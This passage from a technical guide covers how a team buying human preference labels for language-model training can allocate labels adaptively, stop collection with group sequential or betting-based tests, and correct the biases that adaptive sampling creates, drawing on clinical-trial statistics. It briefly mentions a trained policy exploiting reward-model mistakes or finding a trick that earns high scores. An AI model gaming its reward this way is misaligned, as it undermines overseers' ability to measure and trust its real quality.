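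Neither paper compared early labels with late ones. Ibarz and colleagues tested totals of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, but always spread them over time in the same proportions.

Yang and colleagues tested three ways of dividing 30,000 instructions over three rounds of preference training, choosing the pairs with the smallest margins each time. PairRM again supplied the labels, and both PairRM and GPT-4 judged the final policies against GPT-4's own answers.

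| Split | Instructions per round | Win rate, PairRM | Win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| Constant | 10,000 each time | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| Decreasing | 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

The researchers recommend the decreasing split, arguing that a better early policy writes better responses for later rounds. This is plausible, but the scores barely support it. The decreasing split beats the constant one by about three prompts when GPT-4 is the judge and loses by about one when PairRM is. With the benchmark's 805 prompts, a win rate of 13 per cent has a standard error of about 1.2 points, close to the gap between the best and worst scores GPT-4 gave. The paper reports no repeated runs, and another random seed could change the ranking.

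Both judges ranked the increasing split last, but they judged the same three policies, and two judges ranking at random would agree on last place a third of the time. Their agreement is therefore only a weak reason to avoid saving most of the budget for the end, and it doesn't favor a decreasing split over equal rounds.

After an audit of 1,300 labels, the example team has 8,700 left. It could buy 3,500 in the first round, 3,000 in the second and 2,200 in the third. The first purchase is large enough to improve the reward model early, and the team still has about a quarter of the 8,700 for the third round if the policy finds a new way to exploit the reward model.

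### Sending more labels to the better model

The team may finish a round with two promising checkpoints and want to know which is better. It can have raters compare each checkpoint's responses with those of a fixed reference model, then see which checkpoint wins more often. The simplest plan is to split the labels equally between the checkpoints. With response-adaptive randomisation, the team changes the split as results arrive.

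Robertson and colleagues review the many ways of doing this in clinical trials. The oldest is *Thompson sampling*, from 1933, which gives each patient a treatment with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the best one. For the team, the steps are:

1. Start by treating every win rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely for both checkpoints.
2. After each batch of labels, update the range of plausible win rates for each.
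3. Calculate the probability that checkpoint A's true win rate is higher than B's.
4. Send the next label to A with that probability, and otherwise to B.

If model A has won 30 of 50 comparisons and model B 25 of 50, the probability that A is better is about 84 per cent, so A gets about 84 per cent of the next labels. If A has won 300 of 500 and B 250 of 500, B gets fewer than one label in a thousand. Taking the square root of each probability and rescaling them to sum to one divides the labels more evenly. In the first example, this lowers A's share from 84 to 70 per cent.

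Thompson sampling is designed to give more patients the better treatment while the trial is still running. *Neyman allocation* is designed to give the most precise estimate of the difference between treatments. It gives each treatment a share proportional to the standard deviation of its outcomes, which for a win rate *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). A third rule, from Rosenberger and colleagues in 2001, uses √*p* instead, which gives the fewest failures for a given level of statistical power.

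| True win rates | Neyman share for the better model | Fewest-failures share for the better model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 49% | 52% |
| 90% and 60% | 38% | 55% |

When the win rates are 90 and 60 per cent, Neyman allocation gives most of the labels to the worse model, because its results are less predictable. In a clinical trial, that would mean giving more patients the worse treatment. Preference labelling has no such ethical problem, but Neyman allocation saves only about 5 per cent of the labels compared with an even split, and almost none when the win rates are 60 and 50 per cent. It is more useful for numerical ratings. If one model's ratings have twice the standard deviation of the other's, the noisier model should get two-thirds of the ratings, which saves 10 per cent.

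### The debate over power

Critics of response-adaptive randomisation argue that it makes real differences harder to detect. The most obvious reason is that it can split the sample unevenly. If two models' results are about equally noisy, a 20:80 split needs 56 per cent more labels than an even one for the same precision, and a 10:90 split needs 178 per cent more. In simulations of trials with two treatments, Thall and colleagues found that adaptive allocation had less power than equal randomisation and sometimes sent many more patients to the worse treatment.

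Robertson and colleagues respond that this criticism mostly concerns Thompson sampling and closely related rules. They simulated trials of 200 patients in which one treatment worked 35 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. The table shows four of the rules they compared.

| Rule | Average lead of the better treatment, in patients | Chance that the worse treatment leads by more than 20 patients | Average number of successes |
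|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 0 | 6.9% | 60 |
| Thompson sampling | 95 | 13.7% | 65 |
| Gentler version that starts even | 50 | 3.8% | 63 |
| Rule aiming for the fewest-failures split | 17 | 0.3% | 61 |

Thompson sampling produced the most successes of the four, but it was also the most likely to heavily favour the wrong treatment. With 654 patients, enough for equal randomisation to reach 80 per cent power, that risk fell to 4.2 per cent. Targeting the split with the fewest failures almost eliminated it. In earlier simulations by Rosenberger and Hu, a rule that targeted this split had at least as much power as equal randomisation and always fewer failures. In Robertson and colleagues' trial of 200 patients, though, such a rule produced only about one extra success.

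The case for adaptation is stronger with more than two treatments, because researchers can move patients away from those that are clearly failing. In simulations with three treatments, rules aimed at the best overall split raised power by 2 to 4 points, where power meant the chance of showing that the treatments differ at all. But in other simulations with five treatments, common adaptive rules were less likely than equal randomisation to identify the better treatments. Some of the disagreement comes from these different definitions of power.

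Robertson and colleagues also argue that the choice should depend on how many people will benefit after the trial. A trial for a rare disease may include a large share of all patients, so their treatment during the trial matters a great deal. For a common disease, nearly all the benefit comes from reaching the right conclusion. Choosing a language model is much more like the common-disease case, because the raters who read 2,000 responses are few compared with the model's future users, and reading a worse answer does them little harm. The example team should therefore split its labels evenly if it only wants to choose between two checkpoints. If the same labels will also train the chosen model, the team has a reason to give more of them to the likely winner, since comparisons of the loser's responses may soon be less useful.

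### Burn-in periods and minimum shares

A team that does adapt needs some protection against early luck. Under Thompson sampling with no earlier data, one win for A and one loss for B are enough to give A 83 per cent of the next labels.

A 1985 trial of a heart-lung machine for newborn babies shows how adaptive allocation can fail badly. The researchers raised the probability of assigning a treatment each time it succeeded. Eleven babies received the new treatment and survived, while the only baby to receive the standard treatment died. The result was so controversial that other researchers ran a second trial with fixed randomisation, and Robertson and colleagues report that few trials used adaptive allocation for the next 20 years.

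One exception was a trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, which began with a *burn-in period* of equal allocation before the adaptive rule took over. The burn-in should be longer if the team cares about smaller differences. If the true win rates are 60 and 50 per cent, the worse checkpoint is ahead about 16 per cent of the time after 50 labels each, but only 2 per cent after 200 each. With a true gap of three points, it is still ahead about 27 per cent of the time after 200 each.

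A *minimum share* continues the protection after the burn-in. If each checkpoint gets at least 20 per cent of the labels, the team needs at most about 56 per cent more labels than an even split would need for the same precision. According to Robertson and colleagues, such limits also keep standard tests valid in large samples, because each option continues to receive a fixed fraction of the data. The drawback is that the worse model keeps receiving labels after it is clearly worse.

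The team can adjust the split only as often as labels arrive, so weekly deliveries from a vendor allow one change a week. If the whole purchase arrives in a single delivery, the team has no chance to adjust it.

### When raters' standards change partway through

Changing the split partway through can bias the comparison if raters' standards change too. Suppose two checkpoints, A and B, are equally good, and each beats the reference model 60 per cent of the time. Halfway through a purchase of 2,000 labels, the team revises the raters' instructions, and both win rates fall to 50 per cent. The team splits the first 1,000 labels evenly but gives B 80 per cent of the rest, because B was ahead by chance in some early results. The table shows the expected results.

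| Labels | Model A's wins | Model B's wins |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 300 of 500 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Second 1,000 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| All 2,000 | 400 of 700 (57.1%) | 700 of 1,300 (53.8%) |

The pooled rates make A look 3.3 points better because most of its labels come from the more lenient period and most of B's come from the stricter one. The models are equal in both periods, but an ordinary test on the pooled results would find a significant difference about 29 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. More labels make this worse, because they reduce the random error but not the false gap. With 20,000 labels in the same proportions, the test would almost always find a difference that does not exist.

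If the team had kept an even split throughout, both models would have had a pooled rate of 55 per cent. The problem therefore arises only when both the standards and the split change. It resembles the problem with non-concurrent controls, except that here the team creates the imbalance itself.

Robertson and colleagues cite simulations of 100-patient trials in which the control treatment's success rate rose steadily by up to 24 points. Going from no trend to the steepest one raised the false-positive rate from about 9 to almost 15 per cent for a version of Thompson sampling, and from 5 to almost 25 per cent for a rule that puts patients' benefit first. The rate stayed just above 5 per cent for the fewest-failures rule, which keeps the groups closer in size. The researchers who ran the simulations concluded that only changes of more than 25 per cent in the success rate were a serious concern.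 That threshold isn't a safe guide for preference teams, because they usually have far more than 100 observations, and in the example above a ten-point change was enough to matter.

The remedy is to compare the models within each period and then combine the gaps. In the example, the gap is zero in both periods, so any weighted average is also zero. The most precise average weights each period by *n*ₐ*n*_b/(*n*ₐ + *n*_b), where *n*ₐ and *n*_b are the two models' label counts. The weights are 250 for the first period and 160 for the second, or 410 in total. An even split in both periods would have given 500, so the uneven split lost about 18 per cent of the information. A 0:100 split would have given the second period a weight of zero, which is another reason to set a minimum share.

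For this to work, the team must assign labels at random, keep the split fixed within each period, and start a new period whenever the instructions, the raters or the split changes. Changing the split less often therefore simplifies the analysis, and Robertson and colleagues recommend it when trends are likely. If standards drift gradually and nobody can say when, the team can use a re-randomisation test. This test keeps the recorded outcomes in order, reruns the allocation rule thousands of times as if the models were equal, and checks how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the observed one. It protects against unknown trends but can have much less power.

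Comparing the models within each period cancels out any change that affects both equally. But if the new instructions favour one model, for instance because they penalise long answers and A's are longer, the gap between the models really has changed. The team should then choose a checkpoint using only labels made under the new instructions.

### Showing raters both models at once

The team can avoid most of these problems by dropping the reference model and having raters choose between A's and B's responses to the same prompt. Every label then counts for both models, so the labels can't be split unevenly between them. In the example, each model would be expected to win half of the comparisons both before and after the instructions changed, so pooling the two periods would create no false gap.

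Direct comparisons also need fewer labels. Suppose checkpoint A beats the reference model 60 per cent of the time and checkpoint B beats it 50 per cent of the time. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, A beats B 60 per cent of the time. To detect this difference with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level, the team would need about 770 labels if it compared each checkpoint with the reference, but only about 200 if it compared A with B directly. The reference adds noise to both win rates, and each label tells the team about only one checkpoint.

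Ziegler and colleagues ran their validation comparisons this way. Raters saw four responses to the same prompt, two from the initial model and two from the current policy, and the researchers recorded how often raters chose a response from the current policy. A change in the raters' general strictness would have affected all four responses.

Direct comparison becomes harder to organise as the number of checkpoints grows. Eight checkpoints form 28 pairs, whereas comparing each with a fixed reference takes eight sets of labels. But the team doesn't need to cover every pair thoroughly. It can compare two randomly chosen checkpoints on each prompt, so that a change in labelling standards affects all eight about equally. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the choices then gives each checkpoint a score.

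## When to stop buying labels

A team can stop buying labels when it has shown what it wanted to show, for example that raters prefer the new policy to the old one. It can also stop when more labels would cost more than they are worth. A real difference between two models may be too small to justify buying the labels needed to detect it, and a team may know enough to choose which model to release long before it could prove that the model is better.

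### Testing after every batch

Suppose the example team has raters choose between the new policy's response and the old policy's on each prompt. The team tests the win rate after each weekly batch of labels and stops as soon as the result is significant at the 5 per cent level. If the policies are equally good, every test adds to the risk of a false alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the combined risk for equally spaced tests, along with the stricter level that each test needs to keep the combined risk at 5 per cent.

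| Number of tests | Combined risk if each test uses the 5% level | Level each test needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The risk after five tests is lower than the 23 per cent for five independent tests, because each test includes all the earlier labels. But the risk grows with each test, and a team that kept testing forever would be certain to find a significant difference between two identical policies.

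Pocock also surveyed the investigators of 40 cancer trials. Thirty-three had analysed their results during the trial, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. Product teams run the same risk when they watch an experiment on a dashboard. In simulated tests of two product versions, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found false-positive rates above 8 per cent with two looks at the data and 11 per cent with four.

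### Boundaries for planned looks

In a *group sequential design*, researchers decide in advance how many times they will look at the data and how strong the evidence must be each time. Pocock's boundary uses the same significance level at every look. In his example, a lymphoma trial with five looks, tumours had shrunk by the last look in 23 of 67 patients on one drug combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The difference was significant at the 5 per cent level used in an ordinary test, but not at the 1.58 per cent level his boundary requires for five looks. Pocock describes the result as interesting but inconclusive.

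The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is very strict at early looks and close to an ordinary test at the last one. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives formulas for this boundary and Pocock's in terms of *z*, the number of standard errors between the result and no difference. Pocock's boundary is a constant, while the O'Brien–Fleming boundary at look *k* of *K* is a constant times √(*K*/*k*). For five looks at an overall 5 per cent level, the constant is 2.41 for Pocock and 2.04 for O'Brien–Fleming.

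Suppose the example team wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true win rate of 55 per cent. With a single test, it needs about 785 labels. With five looks at the data, it needs at most about 965 labels using Pocock's boundary, or about 805 using O'Brien–Fleming. The table shows the win rate at which the team could stop and declare the new policy better.

| Look | Labels so far, Pocock | Win rate needed | Labels so far, O'Brien–Fleming | Win rate needed |
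|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 193 | 58.7% | 161 | 68.0% |
| 2 | 386 | 56.1% | 322 | 59.0% |
| 3 | 579 | 55.0% | 483 | 56.0% |
| 4 | 772 | 54.3% | 644 | 54.5% |
| 5 | 965 | 53.9% | 805 | 53.6% |

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a simpler boundary, named after Peto, which requires a *p*-value below 0.001 at every early look and the usual 0.05 at the end. It also describes a Brazilian trial of clot removal after a stroke. The researchers had planned for 690 patients but stopped when results from the first 174 crossed the boundary. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2022) explains that stopping a comparison early tends to exaggerate the winner's lead, so the team shouldn't read the observed win rate as the true one.

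Vendors don't always deliver equal batches. *Error spending* handles this by limiting how much of the 5 per cent risk the team may have used once it has a share *t* of the planned labels. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) gives the Pocock version of this limit as 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)*t*). If the first delivery contains 20 per cent of the labels, the team may use 1.5 percentage points of risk on its first test, and if it contains 30 per cent, 2.1 points. The O'Brien–Fleming version allows almost none in either case. The team can schedule tests around deliveries but not around results, so it can't add a test just because the new policy seems to be ahead.

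*Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials* (He, Cro and Billot, 2025) cites earlier work showing that the best time for a single early look at the results is after about half the sample with Pocock's boundary and two-thirds with O'Brien–Fleming, whatever the size of the effect.

### Giving up early

A team can also stop buying labels because a positive result is unlikely, which trial researchers call stopping for *futility*. A common measure is *conditional power*, the chance of a significant result at the end, given the results so far and an assumption about the data still to come. According to Ciolino and colleagues, trials typically stop when conditional power is below 10 to 20 per cent.

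Suppose the new policy has won 240 of the first 483 comparisons in the O'Brien–Fleming plan. It needs about 431 wins to reach significance at 805 labels, so it would have to win 191 of the remaining 322. If its true win rate is 55 per cent, as the team originally hoped, it has about a 5 per cent chance of doing so. If the policies are equal, the chance is close to zero. The team can save the last 322 labels for training.

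Stopping for futility lowers power but doesn't increase false positives, because it only removes chances to declare success. A trial of intensive glucose control after a stroke stopped for futility after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients. About 21 per cent of patients had a good outcome with the intensive treatment and 22 per cent with the standard one. Ciolino and colleagues note that the stopping rule was not binding, so the researchers could have continued if other evidence had justified it.

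### Results that hold at every moment

An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is valid only at a sample size the team chose in advance. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95 per cent probability that all of them contain the true value. The team can therefore check the interval after each new label and stop whenever it likes.

Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, explain why this reduces precision. An ordinary interval uses its whole 5 per cent allowance for error at one sample size, while a confidence sequence spreads it over infinitely many. A team that can afford 10,000 labels gains nothing from a guarantee that still holds at a million. Their alternative, a *confidence horizon*, is valid only between a chosen first and last sample size. It has versions that match the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries when the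 team checks the results after every label. In the Pocock version, if the last sample size is five times the first, the interval extends about 2.74 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. The team therefore needs nearly twice as many labels for an interval of the same width.

Confidence sequences often come from imaginary bets, which Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) describe in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*. Suppose the team starts with $1 and bets 10 per cent of its money on the new policy in each comparison. Its running total, called an *e-process*, grows by 10 per cent when the new policy wins and shrinks by 10 per cent when it loses. If the policies are equal, every bet is fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching $20 is therefore significant at the 5 per cent level, however often the team checks the total. To detect a difference in either direction,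 the team splits its dollar equally between bets on the two policies, so the winning half has to grow about fortyfold to bring the total to $20.

If the true win rate is 55 per cent, the logarithm of the winning half grows by about 0.005 per label. Dividing ln 40 by 0.005 gives an average of about 740 labels if the team sets no maximum. In the next table, each method has a maximum chosen to give it 80 per cent power in the same example.

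| Method | Maximum labels | Average if the true win rate is 55% | Average if the policies are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 785 | 785 | 785 |
| Pocock, five looks | 965 | 625 | 940 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | 805 | 640 | 800 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, a look after every label | 830 | 605 | 820 |
| Betting, a look after every label | 1,060 | 640 | 1,040 |

A test with five O'Brien–Fleming looks needs at most 20 more labels than a single test, and saves about 145 on average if the new policy is as good as the team hoped. Pocock's boundary saves slightly more in that case but uses many more labels if the policies are equal. Betting has the highest maximum here but doesn't require one, so if the result is promising but inconclusive after 1,060 labels, the team can buy more without invalidating the test.

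The number of labels needed depends on the size of the bet. If the true win rate is 53 per cent, a 10 per cent bet needs about 3,700 labels on average, while the ideal 6 per cent bet needs about 2,050. Sokolova and Sokolov found that bet size had a similar effect in simulated trials of a treatment that raised the response rate from 30 to 45 per cent, with up to 200 patients per group and 20 looks. The best bet gave 72 per cent power, while a bet about a third as large gave 12 per cent. An O'Brien–Fleming boundary gave 86 per cent power and stopped after about 140 patients per group on average, the same as the best bet.

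They report that this ranking reverses when researchers check the results after every pair of patients, with 75 per cent power for betting and only 10 per cent for O'Brien–Fleming. The 10 per cent is almost certainly an artefact. If the first two treated patients respond and the first two controls don't, the estimated standard error is zero and *z* is infinite, so the trial stops whatever the boundary. This has a 9.9 per cent chance of happening if the treatment works (0.45² × 0.7²) and a 4.4 per cent chance if it doesn't, which nearly matches the reported power of 10.0 per cent and false-positive rate of 4.3 per cent. With a sensible minimum sample before the first check, O'Brien–Fleming would keep about 86 per cent power. The example team should likewise wait for a first full batch before testing.

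### Sequential tests of language models

Researchers began applying these methods to language model evaluation in earnest in 2026. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to estimate a model's error rate while choosing which answers to have checked. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) and *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) apply similar ideas to leaderboards, where people look at the rankings repeatedly.

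Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use earlier models' results on a benchmark to predict which questions a new model will get right, then use those predictions to choose which questions to ask next. Their confidence sequence stays valid even if the predictions are wrong. However, choosing questions at random sometimes narrowed it faster than their more elaborate rules did. When a rule gives some questions a very small chance of selection, the method has to bet cautiously, because an answer to one of those questions would carry a very large weight. A preference team that wants proof of an improvement can therefore start with random prompts and lose little.

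A valid stopping rule doesn't help if the quantity the team is measuring keeps changing. When people's votes between pairs of models don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, different ways of choosing which models to compare can lead to different rankings, even with unlimited votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which combines votes with predictions from an AI judge, avoids this by fixing the mix of prompts and giving every pair of models equal weight in the final scores.

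### What a decision gains from more labels

The *expected value of sample information* is the expected payoff from making a decision after seeing new labels, minus the expected payoff from deciding now. If no possible result would change the decision, this value is zero, even if the labels would narrow the margin of error.

Suppose the team's best guess is that the new policy beats the old one 51 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Each point above 50 is worth $20,000 if the team releases the new policy, and each point below 50 costs the same. If it has to decide now, it releases the new policy and expects to gain $20,000, but there is a 37 per cent chance that the old policy is better. Labels are valuable because they might reveal that mistake. At $5 per label, the results are:

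| Labels | Expected value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4,800 | $500 | $4,300 |
| 600 | $11,400 | $3,000 | $8,400 |
| 1,600 | $13,500 | $8,000 | $5,500 |
| 6,400 | $14,800 | $32,000 | −$17,200 |

The team should buy about 600 labels, combine them with its initial guess, and release whichever policy then looks better. The margin of error would still be four points either way. Proving a one-point lead with 80 per cent power would take about 19,600 labels, but even perfect knowledge of the win rate would be worth only $15,300. The team should buy that many labels only if it needs to convince someone else, or if a wrong release would do more harm than this calculation assumes.

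Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, choose survey questions by their *expected information gain*, which measures how far an answer is likely to shift the current estimate. They multiply this by the chance that people will answer, since people may skip a question with too many options. The result helps to rank questions, but it can't show when to stop buying labels, because the gain is never negative and doesn't account for the price of a label. Fukuda and Inoue also assume that preferences never change, and they tested the method only in simulation.

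### What training gains from more labels

Labels for training improve the model itself, so the team needs to know how quickly quality rises with their number. For their simulated experiment, Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

w(*n*) = 1 − 0.5(*n*/*a*)^(−*b*)

where w is the win rate against the starting model after *n* labels, *a* is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50 per cent, and *b* controls how fast it rises. The slope of the curve is 0.5*b*(*n*/*a*)^(−*b*)/*n*. Since 0.5(*n*/*a*)^(−*b*) equals 1 − w, this simplifies to

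slope = *b*(1 − w)/*n*

The constant *a* does not affect the slope. The slope is the gain per label as a fraction, so multiplying it by 100 converts it to percentage points. The team should stop buying labels when the value of one percentage point, times 100*b*(1 − w)/*n*, falls below the price of a label.

If *b* is 0.1 and 10,000 labels have already been bought, the next 1,000 raise a win rate of 75 per cent by about a quarter of a point. At $5 per label, they are worth buying only if a point is worth more than about $21,000. The table shows how much this depends on *b*. The last column assumes that a point is worth $50,000.

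| *b* | Gain from the next 1,000 labels | Value of a point needed to justify them | Total labels at which to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 points | $42,100 | 12,400 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 points | $21,100 | 23,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 points | $10,600 | 38,200 |
| 0.4 | 0.94 points | $5,300 | 51,800 |

The team would have trouble estimating *b*. If it is 0.1, doubling the labels from 5,000 to 10,000 raises the win rate only from 73.2 to 75 per cent. With 1,000 human comparisons at each label count, the margin of error on *b* is about 0.2 either way, so the team could rule out only 0.4 among the values in the table. Comparing models trained on 1,000 and 10,000 labels narrows the margin to about 0.06. That still leaves a range from 0.04 to 0.16, which differences between training runs would widen.

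The training method also affects *b*. Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hou and colleagues in which much larger preference datasets brought only insignificant gains. Asghari's group developed its method partly to avoid this problem. A team should therefore fit the curve to its own results.

If a team has old data, *n* should include the number of new labels that data is worth. Labels also come in rounds with fixed costs, so the team should price a whole round. Suppose the example team's old dataset is worth 3,000 new labels, it has trained on 6,500 new ones, and its win rate is 75 per cent. A final round of 2,200 labels costs $13,000, including $2,000 in fixed costs. If *b* is 0.1, the round adds about half a point to the win rate, so it is worth buying if the team values a point at more than $25,000. That threshold is about $63,000 if *b* is 0.04 and $16,000 if *b* is 0.16. A team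 that values a point at $100,000 should therefore buy the round, and one that values it at $10,000 should not. For values between the two thresholds, the decision depends on *b*, so the curve alone is not enough to make it.

### When progress seems to stop

A team can stop too early if it skips these calculations and waits for the reward model's accuracy to level off, as many would. With 650 audit labels, the margin of error on an accuracy of 70 per cent is 3.5 points, so a steady improvement of one point per round would look like a plateau.

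Even a real plateau can come from the training method. The table shows the accuracy Xu and colleagues measured on assistant responses after each iteration, with and without their method's repetition and filtering.

| Iteration | No human labels | Human labels simply added | Human labels with repetition and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.1% | 75.1% | 79.9% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 76.0% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 73.5% | 75.3% | 84.7% |
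| 4 | 74.8% | 75.0% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 75.8% | 87.7% |

A team that saw only the middle column would have concluded that human labels had stopped helping. The right-hand column also levels off by the fifth iteration, but this may not be the limit of what human labels can achieve either. Xu and colleagues corrected labels on only a quarter of the data in their main experiment, then used the resulting reward model to label all of it and trained a new reward model on those labels. Accuracy rose from 89.6 to 91.8 per cent with no more human labels. Correcting only an eighth of the data appeared to limit accuracy because the sample was less varied.

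RLTHF stops when it reaches the desired accuracy or runs out of budget. According to the RLTHF paper, one sign that it has finished early is that most of the pairs it selects for people to label have no clear features that would make one response better. This could mean that the reward model has learned what people want, or that it has missed a feature people would notice, such as a subtle factual error. A team can check by having two raters judge some of these pairs. If the raters agree much more often than chance, the model still has something to learn from the pairs.

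A plateau may also be limited to the current round. All the candidate pairs in a round come from one version of the policy, and once the reward model can predict most of the raters' choices, more labels on that version's responses add little. After the policy trains against the improved reward model, it writes different responses, and some may exploit mistakes that no earlier pair revealed. Before the team stops buying labels for good, it should update the policy and audit the reward model on new responses. If the model's accuracy falls while raters agree with each other as often as before, the team needs labels on those responses.

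Stable predictions are another sign that a team can stop buying labels, and checking for them requires no new ones. The team trains one reward model on all its labels and another without the latest batch, then has both predict the winners of 10,000 unlabelled pairs from the current policy. If the models disagree on 2 per cent of the pairs, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points, the latest batch can't have changed accuracy on such pairs by more than about two points. Stable predictions show that more labels of the same kind won't help much, but they don't show that the reward model is right, because both models can make the same errors.

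The policy's win rate according to the reward model it trained against is the least safe signal. It keeps rising during overoptimisation, so a team could take it as proof that its labels are still helping. It can also level off because the policy has found a trick that earns high scores every time. A separate AI judge is safer, but it may share the reward model's biases. Asghari and colleagues used the same simulated rater to supply the training labels and judge the results, so we can't tell from their experiment whether human judges would have seen the same improvement. A drop in true quality doesn't necessarily mean that more labels are needed, because Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse of earlier online methods by changing the training rule.

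### Evidence from real label purchases

Clinical researchers have used group sequential boundaries for decades, and the same mathematics applies directly to comparing two models. The rules for training labels have much weaker support. None of these studies used a stopping rule to end a paid collection of preference labels and then checked whether it had stopped at the right time. Xu and colleagues revealed labels from existing datasets, and the curve from Asghari and colleagues describes a simulated rater who never tires or changes standards.

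Companies that buy labels repeatedly may have tested such rules privately. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes collecting preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process, and many new teams avoid collecting it by using AI feedback or ready-made reward models. A direct test would also be expensive. With a *b* of 0.1 and a win rate of 75 per cent, confirming the gain from one extra batch of 1,000 labels would take about 200,000 comparisons between the models trained with and without that batch.

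## Biases that adaptive labelling creates, and their remedies

A team saves money when it uses early labels to decide which labels to buy next or when to stop, but simple averages of the resulting labels are biased, and the labels are less representative as training data for later models. Both problems affect how useful the example team's 10,000 new labels will be when the team later reuses them.

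### Why adaptive averages come out too low

Suppose raters prefer a model's responses 50 per cent of the time. The team buys one label for the model, then a second only if the first favours the model.

| Result | Probability | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 50% | 0% |
| Success, then failure | 25% | 50% |
| Success, then success | 25% | 100% |

The expected average is 37.5 per cent. The team stops after a bad start, so no later label can raise the average, but it buys another label after a good start, which often lowers the average.

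The individual labels are sound. If the team repeated the exercise many times and pooled every label, half would be successes, because each run yields an average of 0.75 successes from 1.5 labels. But a team with a single run has only that run's success rate, which is too low on average.

Robertson and colleagues, in their review of response-adaptive randomisation, give a general formula:

bias = −Cov(*N*, *p̂*) / E(*N*)

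Here *N* is the number of labels a model receives and *p̂* is its observed success rate. In the example, their covariance is 0.1875 and the expected value of *N* is 1.5, which gives a bias of −12.5 points. The bias is negative whenever models that look better receive more labels.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that every option's expected average falls below its true rate under a wide class of adaptive rules, including Thompson sampling. In their smallest example, two models get one label each and the third label goes to whichever is ahead, with ties going to the first model. If both true rates are 50 per cent, both expected averages are 43.75 per cent. The bias can narrow or widen the gap between the models. If the first model's true rate is 80 per cent and the second's is 60 per cent, the expected gap is 17.6 points instead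 of 20. If the rates are 40 and 20 per cent, the expected gap is 22.4 points.

Larger samples shrink the bias, and Robertson and colleagues report that it is usually small unless the rule strongly favours the leader or the trial can stop early. Suppose two checkpoints each beat a reference model 50 per cent of the time. A team buys 100 labels for each, then 800 more for whichever is ahead. On average, the early leader's measured win rate is 50.3 per cent and the other's is 47.2, a gap of about three points even though their true win rates are equal. Giving the trailing checkpoint a fifth of the 800 labels halves the gap.

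### Stopping at a good moment, and reporting the best result

Adaptive stopping usually pushes averages up. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) gives the example of a team that buys labels until the first success. If the true success rate is 50 per cent, the expected average is ln 2, or about 69 per cent, because half of all runs end after one label with an average of 100 per cent.

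In their guidance on estimation after adaptive trials, Robertson and colleagues measured the same effect by simulating a two-stage trial modelled on a real one. The trial could stop under an O'Brien–Fleming boundary once it had about 80 per cent of its statistical information. The table shows the difference in success rates between treatment and placebo, in percentage points.

| True difference | Share of trials that stop early | Average estimate if the trial stops early | Average estimate if it continues | Average over all trials |
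|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 18.8 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| 14 | 37% | 19.7 | 11.3 | 14.4 |
| 18 | 65% | 21.2 | 13.2 | 18.4 |

When the true difference was 10 points, trials that stopped early reported nearly twice that, because a trial could cross the boundary so soon only if chance had inflated its estimate. The same bias would affect the example team, which plans five looks at the data. If it stops at the second look, it must report a win rate of at least 59 per cent, even if the true rate is 55 per cent.

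Trials that continue tend to underestimate the effect, so the average over all trials is nearly right. If a team combines results from many experiments but discards the ones that stopped early, since their estimates look exaggerated, it keeps mainly the underestimates. Robertson and colleagues cite work showing that dropping such trials from a combined analysis causes substantial bias, while including them causes little.

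Choosing the checkpoint with the highest observed win rate also tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose eight checkpoints each truly beat the reference half the time, and the team tests each with 400 labels. Each observed win rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the highest of the eight is on average 1.42 standard errors above the true rate. The winner's reported win rate would therefore average about 53.6 per cent. This bias is greatest when the candidates are equally good and almost disappears when one is far ahead, because that one doesn't need luck to win.

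Shin and colleagues call the title of Nie's paper misleading for practitioners, because the proof applies only when the option and the stopping time are fixed in advance. When a team sends more labels to the leader, stops once the lead looks clear and then reports the winner's average, the first step biases that average downward and the other two bias it upward. Shin and colleagues prove that the net bias is upward for one widely used algorithm, but in general it can go either way.

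### Correcting an estimate afterwards

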